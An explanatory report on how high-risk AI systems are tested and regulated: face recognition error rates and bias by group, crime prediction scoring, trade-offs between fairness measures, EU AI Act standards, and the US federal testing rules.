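Face recognition is the high-risk use that comes closest to having a common test. Government laboratories run competing products on the same hidden photographs and publish the error rates. Tools that predict crime have no standing test of this kind, partly because nobody has a complete record of the crimes they are meant to predict.

### Two errors and one threshold

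A face recognition program compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. The organisation that runs the system chooses a threshold, and the program treats the photographs as showing the same person if their score reaches it. This can go wrong in two ways:

- the false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold;
- the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that fall short of it.

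A higher threshold produces fewer false matches and more false non-matches.

Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, but police usually compare a face with everyone on a list, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. By the formula for repeated attacks, someone who is not on a list of *N* people has a 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ chance of matching at least one of them, where *f* is the false match rate. This is close to *N* × *f* when that product is small. As Grother explained in *Face Recognition* (2026), a presentation on NIST's work, a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 cheats should expect five false alerts a day, even with a false match rate of one in a million.

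Police may scan larger crowds against longer lists. Suppose cameras at a railway station scan 20,000 people against a watchlist of 5,000, and ten people on the list walk past. The system makes about 100 million comparisons. The error rates below are invented:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50 million |
| Expected false alerts | 100 | 2 |
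| Listed people recognised | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 92% | 22% |

At the lower threshold, officers who acted on every alert would stop about 11 people by mistake for each person they were looking for. At the higher threshold, they would make almost no mistaken stops but would miss two more people on the list.

### How NIST compares vendors

Developers from any country can send NIST their face recognition software for free. They submit it as a compiled program, so NIST can run it without seeing how it works. NIST tests it on photographs that the developers never see (a blind test set). For the programs submitted in November 2018, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* used four collections: frontal mugshots, profile views, webcam photographs and "wild" images.

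Each vendor scores matches on its own scale, so it would make no sense to use the same threshold for every product. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Idemia's program scored the pair at 6,803.72 and Paravision's at 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches. For database searches, NIST sets each product's threshold so that three in every 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database return a false match. It then compares how often the products miss people who are in it, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. Because the false match rate is the same for every product, the one that misses fewer people is better on those photographs.

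The ranking depends on the type of photograph. In the round that Biometric Update describes, NEC led half the categories, but Cloudwalk led for faces in full profile and SenseTime for webcam images. Vendors can choose which results to advertise. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had achieved top performance in NIST's latest search benchmark. Because NIST publishes the results for every category, a police force can check how the product performed on images like its own.

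The tests also show rapid progress. Two programs from 2014 failed to match the Lennon photographs. Grother judged in 2026 that a search with a recent leading program will succeed every time if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable. NIST does not certify products or set a pass mark. EU law can require an outside body to assess biometric systems, but it sets no maximum error rate either.

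### Error rates by group

In a 2019 study, NIST found that the accuracy of most face recognition algorithms it tested varied with sex, age and race. False match rates varied much more than false non-match rates. For many algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. They were also more common for women, the very young and the old. The most accurate algorithms generally had smaller gaps.

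These algorithms are now out of date, but large gaps persist in some newer ones. NIST now measures false matches between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, using good portraits and one fixed threshold per algorithm. Grother reports that an algorithm Innovatrics submitted in 2023 wrongly matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. A police force that knew only the average rate would badly underestimate the risk to some of these groups.

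False non-matches and false matches tend to have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes many false non-matches to poor photography, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or points at the wrong height for a very tall person. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, and one possible cause is that the training data included too few faces from a group. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits that explanation. Better lighting would therefore reduce false non-matches but leave most of the gap between groups in false matches.

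### The search tool for the UK's police database

The UK's Police National Database contains more than 19 million custody photographs. Police search it about 25,000 times a month, using images from sources such as CCTV, phones and video doorbells, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, tested the search software, made by Cognitec, and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). NPL used photographs of 401 people, most of them from acting agencies, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnic group. With no threshold, the top result was correct in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. All of these searches were for people in the database. If someone is not in it, a search with no threshold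 always returns the wrong people.

To measure that risk, the NPL ran 3,914 searches after removing the person's own photograph. The table gives the share of searches that found the right person when they were there, followed by the share that returned a false match when they were not:

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
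| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women returned a false match about 100 times as often as searches for white women (9.9 against 0.1 per cent). A false match puts the person in the returned custody photograph at risk, and she usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search image. At 0.90, the software returned no false matches but missed 13 per cent of Black people, 9 per cent of white people and 2 per cent of Asian people. No threshold in the table makes both error rates equal across groups.

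Police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024, after an earlier NPL review. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent.

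This fall is much larger than the NPL's test would suggest, where raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost fewer than 2 per cent of correct matches. Real police images may score lower than the NPL's photographs, so that a higher threshold discards many correct matches, or many of the lost leads may have been wrong. The police figures do not show which explanation is right because they count all possible matches, correct or not. The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to say which threshold police now use, so outsiders do not know which row of the table is closest to current practice.

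The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late 2025, which it called disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Police were also using version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was available, and its developer, Cognitec, said that its upgrades had greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A shared baseline would need to require published results and a new test for each version.

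### When "no significant difference" is weak evidence

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and expected to bring it into use in 2026. It says the algorithm has "no statistically significant bias". The NPL counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, or if they make no practical difference to the people affected.

The absence of a statistically significant difference between groups is a poor pass mark, because a smaller test is less likely to detect a difference and is therefore easier to pass. When the NPL tested the Cognitec software at a threshold of 0.85, the false match rate was 1.2 per cent for Black women and zero for white people. The NPL considered the variation at that threshold too small to be significant, but its test included only 60 Black women. Even the 9.9 per cent rate at the lower threshold has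 a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 15 per cent. A better rule would set a maximum false match rate and require the upper end of every group's confidence interval to fall below it.

Thresholds also determined the outcome when the NPL tested the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras in London in 2023. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy notes that differences between groups were insignificant at a threshold of 0.6 or above. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports a significant imbalance at 0.58 and 0.56, with more false matches for Black people. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* explains that the NPL has since tested another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, using the same method and photographs. Police forces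 can therefore compare the two products, which is rare for high-risk systems.

### What laboratory tests leave out

**Image quality.** The NPL's photographs were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A doorbell camera at night may capture far less detail. Grother shows that very low resolution can cause false matches as well as misses, because blurred faces resemble each other. Old photographs also cause problems, particularly for people who were young when police took them. One Clearview AI algorithm missed 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men whose stored photographs were taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

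**Database size.** The police database is more than 100 times as large as the one in the NPL's test. If every comparison carries the same independent risk of a false match, a rate of 0.2 per cent per search with 180,000 photographs rises to about 19 per cent with 19 million. This estimate is rough, because the real database has a different mix of people and NIST notes that a significant minority of search algorithms do not follow this formula. A force should not assume that a threshold that worked in a small test will work in a database of millions.

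**Operators.** The Home Office stresses that trained officers review every result, but the NPL did not test how well they do so. In a 2015 experiment by White, Dunn and colleagues, which Grother cites, people checking candidate lists from a passport database made mistakes on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, although specialist facial examiners did considerably better. In the United States, police arrested Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks after face searches returned the wrong man. By November 2025, UK forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake. A laboratory could test officers' judgement by including some candidate lists that omit the right person.

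Even an unbiased algorithm can put one group at greater risk of false matches if that group makes up more of the watchlist. Suppose false matches occur only within a group, at a rate of one in 10 million, and a watchlist contains 80,000 people from group A and 20,000 from group B. A passer-by from group A then has a 0.8 per cent chance of a false match, and one from group B a 0.2 per cent chance. The mix of people police search for also affects each group's share of false matches. In the NPL's test at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37 per cent of the top false matches when searches were spread evenly over groups, but 9 per cent when the mix followed arrest figures. A laboratory can measure the algorithm, but each force would have to publish the make-up of its own lists and searches.

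### Forecasting where crime will happen

Police use some crime prediction tools to decide where to patrol. In 2023 Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of the news site The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that one such tool, Geolitica (formerly PredPol), made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5 per cent, matched a later report of the predicted type of crime. The rate was 0.6 per cent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 per cent for burglaries.

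A patrol can prevent the crime that a tool predicted, which would make a good prediction look wrong. This is unlikely to explain the low hit rate in Plainfield, because a police captain there said officers had rarely used the tool, if at all. However, a low hit rate does not prove that a tool is useless, because burglaries are so rare on any one block in any one shift that even the best possible forecast would usually be wrong. If a randomly chosen block had a 0.1 per cent chance of a crime, a tool with a 0.4 per cent hit rate would be right four times as often as a random choice.

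A fairer measure is the prediction accuracy index:

index = share of crimes in the flagged area ÷ share of the city flagged.

A crime prediction tool can be scored by dividing the percentage of crimes it captures by the percentage of the city it flags. A tool that flags 1 per cent of a city and captures 10 per cent of its burglaries scores 10. Testers should compare this with a simple map of last year's burglaries, which might score 8 and cost nothing. In a 2015 study of trials in Los Angeles and Kent, Mohler and colleagues found that their algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. Some of the researchers had helped to found PredPol, so an independent test would carry more weight.

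The US National Institute of Justice ran something close to a common test in 2017. It asked entrants to submit crime forecasts for Portland, Oregon, before the forecast period began, then scored every entry with the same measures. This design keeps test items from leaking into training data, because the crimes have not happened when entrants submit their forecasts.

### Why recorded crime is a flawed target

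All these scores measure accuracy against police records, but the records depend partly on where police look. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 drug offences a month, and each patrol discovers five. Police send 20 patrols to the first district and 10 to the second, so they record 100 offences in one and 50 in the other. A tool trained on those records predicts more crime in the first district, so police send ten more patrols there. They then record 150 offences, which makes the prediction look right even though both districts have the same number of offences.

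In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug arrests in Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The study was a simulation, and drug offences are an extreme case because police discover most of them. Victims usually report burglaries, so those records depend less on patrols, though people who distrust the police may report fewer of them. A common test could exclude offences that are mostly discovered by police and check the remaining records against victim surveys.

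Tools that score individuals have the same problem. A "reoffending" score usually predicts whether police will arrest someone again, so a score that predicts arrests accurately can still be misleading about crime.

### Why a risk score cannot be fair in every sense

Suppose a tool labels people as high or low risk in two groups of 1,000. In each group, 60 per cent of those labelled high risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those labelled low risk, so the labels mean the same thing in both. The groups differ only in their base rate (the share who reoffend), which is 50 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B.

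| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk | 750 | 250 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 50 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Share of reoffenders wrongly labelled low risk | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

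The labels are equally calibrated for both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be labelled high risk in group A as in group B.

In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova showed that this follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the base rate, PPV the share of high-risk labels that are right, FPR the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk, and FNR the share of reoffenders labelled low risk. The correct high-risk labels make up a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying by (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV gives the incorrect ones, and dividing by the share of non-reoffenders, 1 − *p*, gives

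FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR).

If a tool has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for two groups that reoffend at different rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ, unless it produces no false positives or never correctly identifies a reoffender.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with any number of levels in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a score is calibrated, its average over a group equals the base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. Then

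*p* = (1 − *p*) × *x* + *p* × *y*, so *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

Two groups with different base rates can share the same *x* and *y* only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the score predicts perfectly.

Equalising the error rates replaces one kind of unfairness with another. If the tool wrongly labelled 20 per cent of non-reoffenders as high-risk and missed 30 per cent of reoffenders in both groups, a high-risk label would be right 78 per cent of the time in group A and 60 per cent in group B. A judge who treated the label as equally reliable for everyone would be too harsh on group B.

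This conflict explains a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used by American courts, in which both sides cited correct figures. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that those ratings were about equally reliable for both groups, since 63 per cent of the Black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants rated medium or high risk reoffended.

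### Choosing a fairness measure

A common standard therefore has to choose which measure to equalise, and one reasonable basis is the harm an error does. If police visit people because of their scores, those wrongly flagged bear most of the harm, which favours limiting the gap in false positive rates between groups. If a judge reads the score as a probability, calibration matters more, because without it the same score can indicate different levels of risk for defendants from different groups. Separate thresholds for each group could equalise one of the error rates but may be unlawful, as separate cut-off scores are in American hiring.

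A fairness measure also needs a minimum for accuracy. In 2021 the National Institute of Justice held a contest to predict reoffending among people on parole in Georgia. One of its scoring rules multiplied accuracy by a penalty for any gap between Black and white false positive rates, counting a person as flagged if their predicted risk was at least 50 per cent. George Mohler and Michael Porter found that entrants could match or beat sophisticated methods by capping every prediction just below 50 per cent. The tool then flagged nobody, so both false positive rates were zero and the gap disappeared. A standard could prevent this by requiring a tool to identify a minimum share of reoffenders in each group. It should also require providers to publish results for the measures that the standard does not equalise, so that courts, police and the people being scored can see how that choice disadvantages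 each group.

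## How the European Union turns legal duties into technical standards

EU lawmakers wrote general duties into the AI Act and left the technical detail to two private standards bodies. The Act does not limit which errors a reoffending score or a hiring tool may make, or how often, and the standards bodies' drafts so far leave those limits to each provider.

Since 1985, EU product law has set broad requirements for goods such as toys and lifts, and European standards have described how to meet them. The European Commission defended this method in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It argued that standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and other groups.

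### What the AI Act requires of testing

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks, partly by testing it before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider of the hiring tool might decide before testing that the tool must put forward at least 90 per cent of qualified applicants, and could not switch to a measure that makes the tool look better after seeing the results. But the provider chooses the 90 per cent figure itself. Article 9 also requires the provider to reduce risks to an acceptable level, but does not set that level.

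Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy levels, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. The supermarket would receive a figure for its hiring tool, but might not be able to compare it with a rival's if the two providers used different metrics. One could declare that 92 per cent of the applicants its tool puts forward are qualified, and the other that its tool finds 88 per cent of the qualified applicants. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage common benchmarks and measurement methods, which would make comparison easier, but it has no deadline.

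Robustness here means coping with errors and inconsistencies, such as a CV submitted as a crooked phone photograph. The cybersecurity duty covers deliberate manipulation, including, where appropriate, inputs designed to make the system make mistakes.

Neither article mentions red-teaming, but the cybersecurity duty probably requires some in practice, because a provider can hardly show that its tool withstands instructions hidden in a CV without testing it against such instructions. The provider still decides how many attacks to try, who carries them out and what share of them may succeed.

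The AI Act explicitly requires red-teaming only for the largest general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to carry out and document "adversarial testing", using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. If the hiring tool runs on such a model, the model's developer must red-team the model, but the company that sells the tool has no express duty to do any red-teaming. No harmonised standard describes the testing, even for the large models. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested one by October 2026 and instead pointed developers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

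### From a request to a legal presumption

A harmonised standard begins with a formal request from the Commission. In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was published, the Commission sent one to the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, had existed since June 2021. Experts from companies, universities, trade unions and consumer groups join it through their national standards bodies and write the drafts. Commission officials attend as observers, explaining the law and pointing out problems, but they do not draft or vote.

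When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. Their members, who come from 34 countries, then vote on the final text. Seven of these countries, including the UK and Türkiye, are outside the EU.

The Commission checks the adopted standard against the AI Act and its own request. Its checklist covers, among other things, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices, whether others could reproduce the tests, and whether the requirements concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, in which case the Commission may keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

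Publication of the reference to a standard creates a presumption of conformity, which covers only the legal requirements listed in an annex to the standard. The European Commission explains in a page of questions and answers that public authorities then have to prove that a provider following the standard does not comply. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they then have to prove compliance in another way.

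### One finished standard

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, some of which the table combines. The two organizations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025. By late October 2026, only the quality management standard had appeared in the Official Journal.

| Area | What a standard could settle for the hiring tool | State in October 2026 |
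|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Who approves a release and keeps the test records | EN 18286, in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | How the provider decides which risks are acceptable | prEN 18228, a draft sent out for comment in May |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | What the tool records and what recruiters can see | In development |
| Data quality and governance | Whether the training data represent the applicants | In development, with a separate draft on bias |
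| Accuracy and robustness | How to count missed applicants and misread CVs | In development |
| Cybersecurity | How to protect the tool from hidden instructions | In development |
| Conformity assessment | How the provider or an outside body checks compliance | In development |

The finished standard, EN 18286, applies to every sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Following the standard helps a provider show that it meets Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The standard covers processes, so it does not limit, for example, how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may miss. Until the Commission cites other standards, no provider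 can claim a presumption of conformity with Article 9 or 15.

ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting and worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, nonetheless welcomed the standard for turning legal requirements into processes that can be verified, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). A provider without such processes would struggle to produce trustworthy test results.

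The Commission could have saved time by accepting ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI, but it concluded that the standard's concept of risk and overall aims differed too much from the AI Act's. It also found problems in JTC 21's own work. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and one of their main concerns was how detailed the technical requirements were.

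### Why the risk standard has no pass mark

The draft most directly relevant to testing is prEN 18228, published as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, such as a rejected applicant's loss, but excludes risks to the organisation itself, such as a lawsuit against the provider.

The provider's managers first adopt a policy for deciding what risk is acceptable, and the provider turns that policy into objective criteria. It then lists what could go wrong in normal use and foreseeable misuse, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. It compares these estimates with its criteria, tests the system, adds precautions and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After release, it keeps collecting information and acts on what it learns. The chapter on testing covers test plans, trials under real conditions,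 and the monitoring and reporting of tests.

Every provider would go through the same steps, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose one provider allows its triage tool to miss one heart attack in 1,000, and another allows one in 100. By the 3/*n* rule, the first provider would need about 3,000 heart-attack cases without a miss to support its claim, and the second about 300. If each tool just met its limit and assessed 10,000 heart-attack patients, the first tool would miss 10 and the second 100. Both providers could have objective criteria, a test plan and complete records, and the one with the weaker limit would have spent less on testing.

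The draft puts some pressure on the second provider, who must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. If most triage tools missed one heart attack in 1,000, a limit of one in 100 would be hard to justify. But an authority could make that argument only if someone had tested the tools in a comparable way. Once the Commission cites the standard, the authority would also have to overcome the presumption of conformity, with no figure in the law or the standard to rely on.

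JTC 21 can make the usual argument for a process standard, that no single number would suit every use. The sentence about risk levels also follows, almost word for word, the scope of ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The lack of numerical limits matters less for medical devices because many kinds of device have their own standards that set them. Hiring and triage tools have no equivalent standards in the EU.

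Risks to fundamental rights are especially hard to fit into this method. A provider can estimate how often a triage tool will delay treatment and how badly patients will suffer. It is less clear how severe the harm is when a hiring tool passes over a qualified applicant because of her age, or whether any rate of such decisions is acceptable. The draft's annex on setting criteria for interference with rights is informative, meaning providers do not have to follow it.

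When the Commission reviews the final version, it will have to decide whether this much freedom is compatible with a checklist that warns against arbitrary choices. It could accept the standard on the ground that each provider's criteria must be objective and documented.

### Why the duties start later

Articles 9 and 15 were due to apply to hiring tools and the other uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force six days before that date, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text. The regulation postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. It also takes machinery out of the full high-risk regime and requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the separate machinery rules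 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

The main reasons were the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Without standards, each provider would have had to decide for itself what level of accuracy was "appropriate", and risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover if an authority disagreed. Large companies can pay lawyers and testers to reduce that uncertainty more easily than small ones can.

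The delay leaves the people these systems assess less protected. For another 16 months, a provider can sell a hiring tool in the EU without meeting the Act's testing duties. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the effect on fundamental rights and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. The argument for delay is also weaker for some duties, because a provider does not need a European standard to choose a measure and a threshold, write them down and test its product before release.

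Postponing the duties will have some effects beyond 2027, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began, until the provider significantly changes their design. A later start lets more systems qualify for this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities, such as police forces and state schools, must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private employer could keep using an older, exempt hiring tool.

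The Commission originally proposed that the duties begin once standards or other support were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. The final law uses fixed dates, so slow drafting cannot automatically postpone the duties again, but they will apply even if JTC 21 has not finished. In early December 2026, JTC 21 had slightly less than a year left before the 2027 date, and EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect.

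### If the standards fail

Article 41 lets the Commission write the technical rules itself, as common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards, including ones that do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. It can do so only if no suitable standard has been cited in the Official Journal and none is likely to be within a reasonable time. A provider that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard covering the same requirements, it must repeal the corresponding specifications.

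Common specifications can include pass marks, as they already do for some medical tests in the EU. Specifications that the Commission adopted in 2022 require most laboratory screening tests for HIV to give a negative result for at least 99.5 per cent of uninfected blood donors, in a sample of at least 5,000. Specifications for AI systems could likewise set a minimum sample size and a maximum rate of missed heart attacks or false face matches. Setting a pass mark would be harder for hiring systems, because employers disagree about who is qualified.

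The missed deadlines probably already satisfy one of the conditions. But the Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### The dispute over private standard-setting

A pass mark for a police or hiring system is partly a political choice, because it determines how many people may suffer a given error. Critics object to private bodies making such choices out of public view. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors business lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the experts' employers, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes made public.

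Its case relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to supervise them. In 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to certain harmonised standards. The Commission replied that these principles apply only after it has cited a standard in the Official Journal, because drafts have no legal effect. That is a plausible reading of the judgments, but once a standard has been cited, it is too late for outsiders to influence its text.

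The European Commission (2025) had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted a duty to monitor the drafting in detail and review the results, but said it could not interfere with technical content that met the legal requirements.

Nobody outside the committee can easily check who is writing the standards. Participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent, and even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission cited an internal survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The survey is evidence against the claim that industry dominates the committee, but its results are on a platform that requires a login, and the independents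 may include consultants with industry clients. Head counts also do not measure influence, which depends on who has time to write drafts and attend meetings.

The Commission decided against applying the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge the committee needs. This is a good argument against banning industry experts, but disclosing who employs them would exclude nobody. Disclosure would also let outsiders see, for example, whether the experts who opposed a numerical limit worked for companies that would have to meet it.

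CEN and CENELEC defended their procedures in a statement attached to the Commission's reply. They pointed to the public enquiry and said they had done more to inform the public than is customary for other standards, including through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Their rules still restrict working documents to participating organisations.

On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records her conclusions that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies' procedures more transparent, a request her office announced two days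 later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She cannot force the Commission to comply, and the Commission's own power over CEN and CENELEC is uncertain. In an April letter, Anjinho (2026) had asked to discuss whether the Commission has legal instruments to require more transparency from the two bodies while they draft standards.

Some critics think that certain questions do not belong in standards at all, even if standard-setting becomes more transparent. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argued that EU law should not use standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. On that view, experts could standardise how to measure the gap between two groups' selection rates, but elected lawmakers should decide how large a gap the law allows.

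The rules for standard-setting may change. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reported in October that the Commission had proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law that governs its relationship with CEN and CENELEC. The European Parliament and member states could use the negotiations to make disclosure compulsory, but a new law may come too late for the AI standards that providers need by December 2027.

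## Testing rules in the United States and China

While the EU waits for its technical standards, the United States and China have testing rules in force. The American rules cover hiring, healthcare and policing, but only where federal agencies use the AI, and they set no pass marks. China has set numerical pass marks, but they apply to chatbots and other services that generate content for the public, and the tests mostly measure whether that content is prohibited.

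### The seven practices for federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which Vought issued in April 2025, gave agencies a year to apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI. The first requires each agency to "develop pre-deployment testing" and draw up plans for reducing risks, both of which must "reflect expected real-world outcomes". The agency must also state the benefits it expects from the AI.

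An agency that cannot see a product's code, model or data still has to test it. The agency can send the product inputs and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. The second method is weaker because the vendor sees the test items and runs the test itself. The memorandum encourages but does not require agencies to make sure that vendors do not train their systems on test data.

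The other six practices are:

- a written impact assessment before deployment, covering expected benefits, the quality of the data, costs, and effects on privacy and civil rights;
- monitoring for poor performance and harm after deployment;
- training for the staff who operate the AI;
- human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, for people whom a decision harms;
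- a way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate.

If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. But its chief AI officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to the White House budget office, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the officer certifies them.

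The memorandum sets no minimum number of test cases, no measure of accuracy and no maximum error rate. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Federal Bureau of Prisons buy the same triage tool. Both could comply even if one tested it on 5,000 patients and accepted one missed heart attack in 100, while the other tested it on 200 and accepted one in 20.

The memorandum does not bind private firms, and it excludes national security systems. A vendor may have to supply test results to win a federal contract, but it could sell the same product to a private hospital without them. Private employers are subject to discrimination law and to state and city rules such as New York City's bias audit requirement.

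### What agencies did at the deadline

Federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, and GovExec (2026) counted 445 that the agencies had classed as high-impact. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the seven practices. FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies and checked their public inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The table gives the main results.

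| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, which removes personal details from text |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported full compliance and completed the entries for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Reported safeguards for its one high-impact use, but listed monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete |
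| State | Met some requirements for two uses, with no information about appeals; retired a third |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
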